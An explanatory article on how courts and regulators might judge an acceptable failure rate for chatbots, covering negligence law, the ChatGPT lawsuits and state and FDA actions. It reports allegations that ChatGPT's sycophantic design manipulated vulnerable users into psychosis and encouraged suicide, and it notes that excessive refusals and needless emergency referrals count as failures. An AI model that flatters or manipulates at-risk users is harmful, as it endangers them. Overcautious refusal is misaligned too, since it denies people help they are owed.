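In a negligence case, the central question is whether the company took reasonable care. American lawyers often explain this with a formula from a 1947 ruling by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution whose burden B was less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L,

where P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. Suppose a safeguard would cost $20 million a year and prevent three deaths. If each death counts as a loss of $13 million, roughly the value that the US Department of Transportation uses, the expected harm is $39 million, and leaving out the safeguard is negligent. Juries rarely do this sum, and B should include any loss of usefulness to other people.

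The formula does not set an acceptable failure rate. A company that failed one person in a million could be negligent if it had ignored a cheap fix, while a company with a much higher rate might not be if no reasonable precaution would have helped. Negligence law is therefore closer to the British standard than to a fixed limit.

Under California's law on design defects, a family can argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits, considering whether a safer design was feasible. The families suing OpenAI object to what they call ChatGPT's "sycophantic design," so a less agreeable model is an obvious candidate for the safer design. Benefits to other users count when weighing risks against benefits, because a design that protected one group by making the product useless would not be a reasonable alternative.

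These rules may not apply to chatbots as they do to other products. Besides the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists as unsettled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies and whether companies can use Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

An earlier case against Character.AI, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, resolved few of these questions. The National Law Review article says that the federal court treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that the court left that question open. The parties settled before the court reached the merits.

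A June 2026 ruling on social media may help the families. A California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) explains that the judge distinguished the platforms' design from the content on them. But Meta expects to win on appeal, and the distinction is harder to draw for a chatbot, because its design causes harm through the words it writes.

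### Where the lawsuits stand

In the coordinated California proceeding, no court has yet decided whether ChatGPT was defective or whether OpenAI was negligent. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the original 12 cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In four, the plaintiffs base part of their negligence claim on a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

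Tech Justice Law expects the Habib suit to join the proceeding, along with two others it filed in October for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. Hill and Works, who are now recovering, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led them into psychosis.

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that on September 28, Florida asked for a temporary order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails. Digital Policy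 Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the request as under deliberation.

The eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14 rely on consumer protection law. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at serious risk, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). In these cases, the company's public statements matter as much as the chatbot's failure rate. A company that published an honest failure rate would be harder to accuse of deception than one that called its product safe.

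Texas followed with a lawsuit against OpenAI on October 23. According to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*, the state wants a court to bar minors in Texas from using ChatGPT. It also wants an independent evaluator to approve each new model before OpenAI releases it to Texans. OpenAI said it had worked closely with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce risks, and that it supports industry-wide rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

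### The FDA's approach

The FDA weighs a medical device's benefits against its risks, ideally before the device reaches patients. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, by July 2026 the agency had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health. The products in the FDA's pilot program reached the market without that authorization, on condition that their makers collect data on how patients do.

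An FDA advisory committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe for depression. Its members were more comfortable with using it for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression, and they wanted trials to account for false negatives. But the chair said the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The FDA's authority covers products intended for medical use, so it may not cover a general-purpose chatbot that people happen to use for support.

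The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper considers how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that needless referrals to emergency care and excessive refusals would also count as failures, so a chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to a hospital.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward. This trade may be unavoidable for failures too rare to appear in a trial, although patients would be the first to experience them.

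The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that it is not guidance and does not change policy. Comments on the paper closed on October 19. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says a formal policy could take months or years.

### Whether anyone has named a number

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have set an acceptable failure rate for chatbots that talk to people at risk, and the state laws on crisis protocols do not contain one. The FDA's discussion paper suggests comparing devices with clinicians. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out, however, that the FDA's paper does not discuss how manufacturers should develop the requirements that their pass marks would depend on.

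In practice, companies decide what failure rate is acceptable. Whenever a company releases a model or chooses a classifier's threshold, it accepts some rate of failure, usually without publishing it. A jury can later find that the company should have done more, but a verdict about one death does not establish what rate other companies should aim for.

A useful limit would need to specify the denominator of the failure rate and be stricter for dangerous instructions than for clumsy referrals. A small company with few at-risk users would also need to be able to test whether its chatbot meets the limit.

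If a court granted Texas's request, the independent evaluator would need a rule for which models pass. That could be the first time anyone outside an AI company had to decide how many failures are too many.
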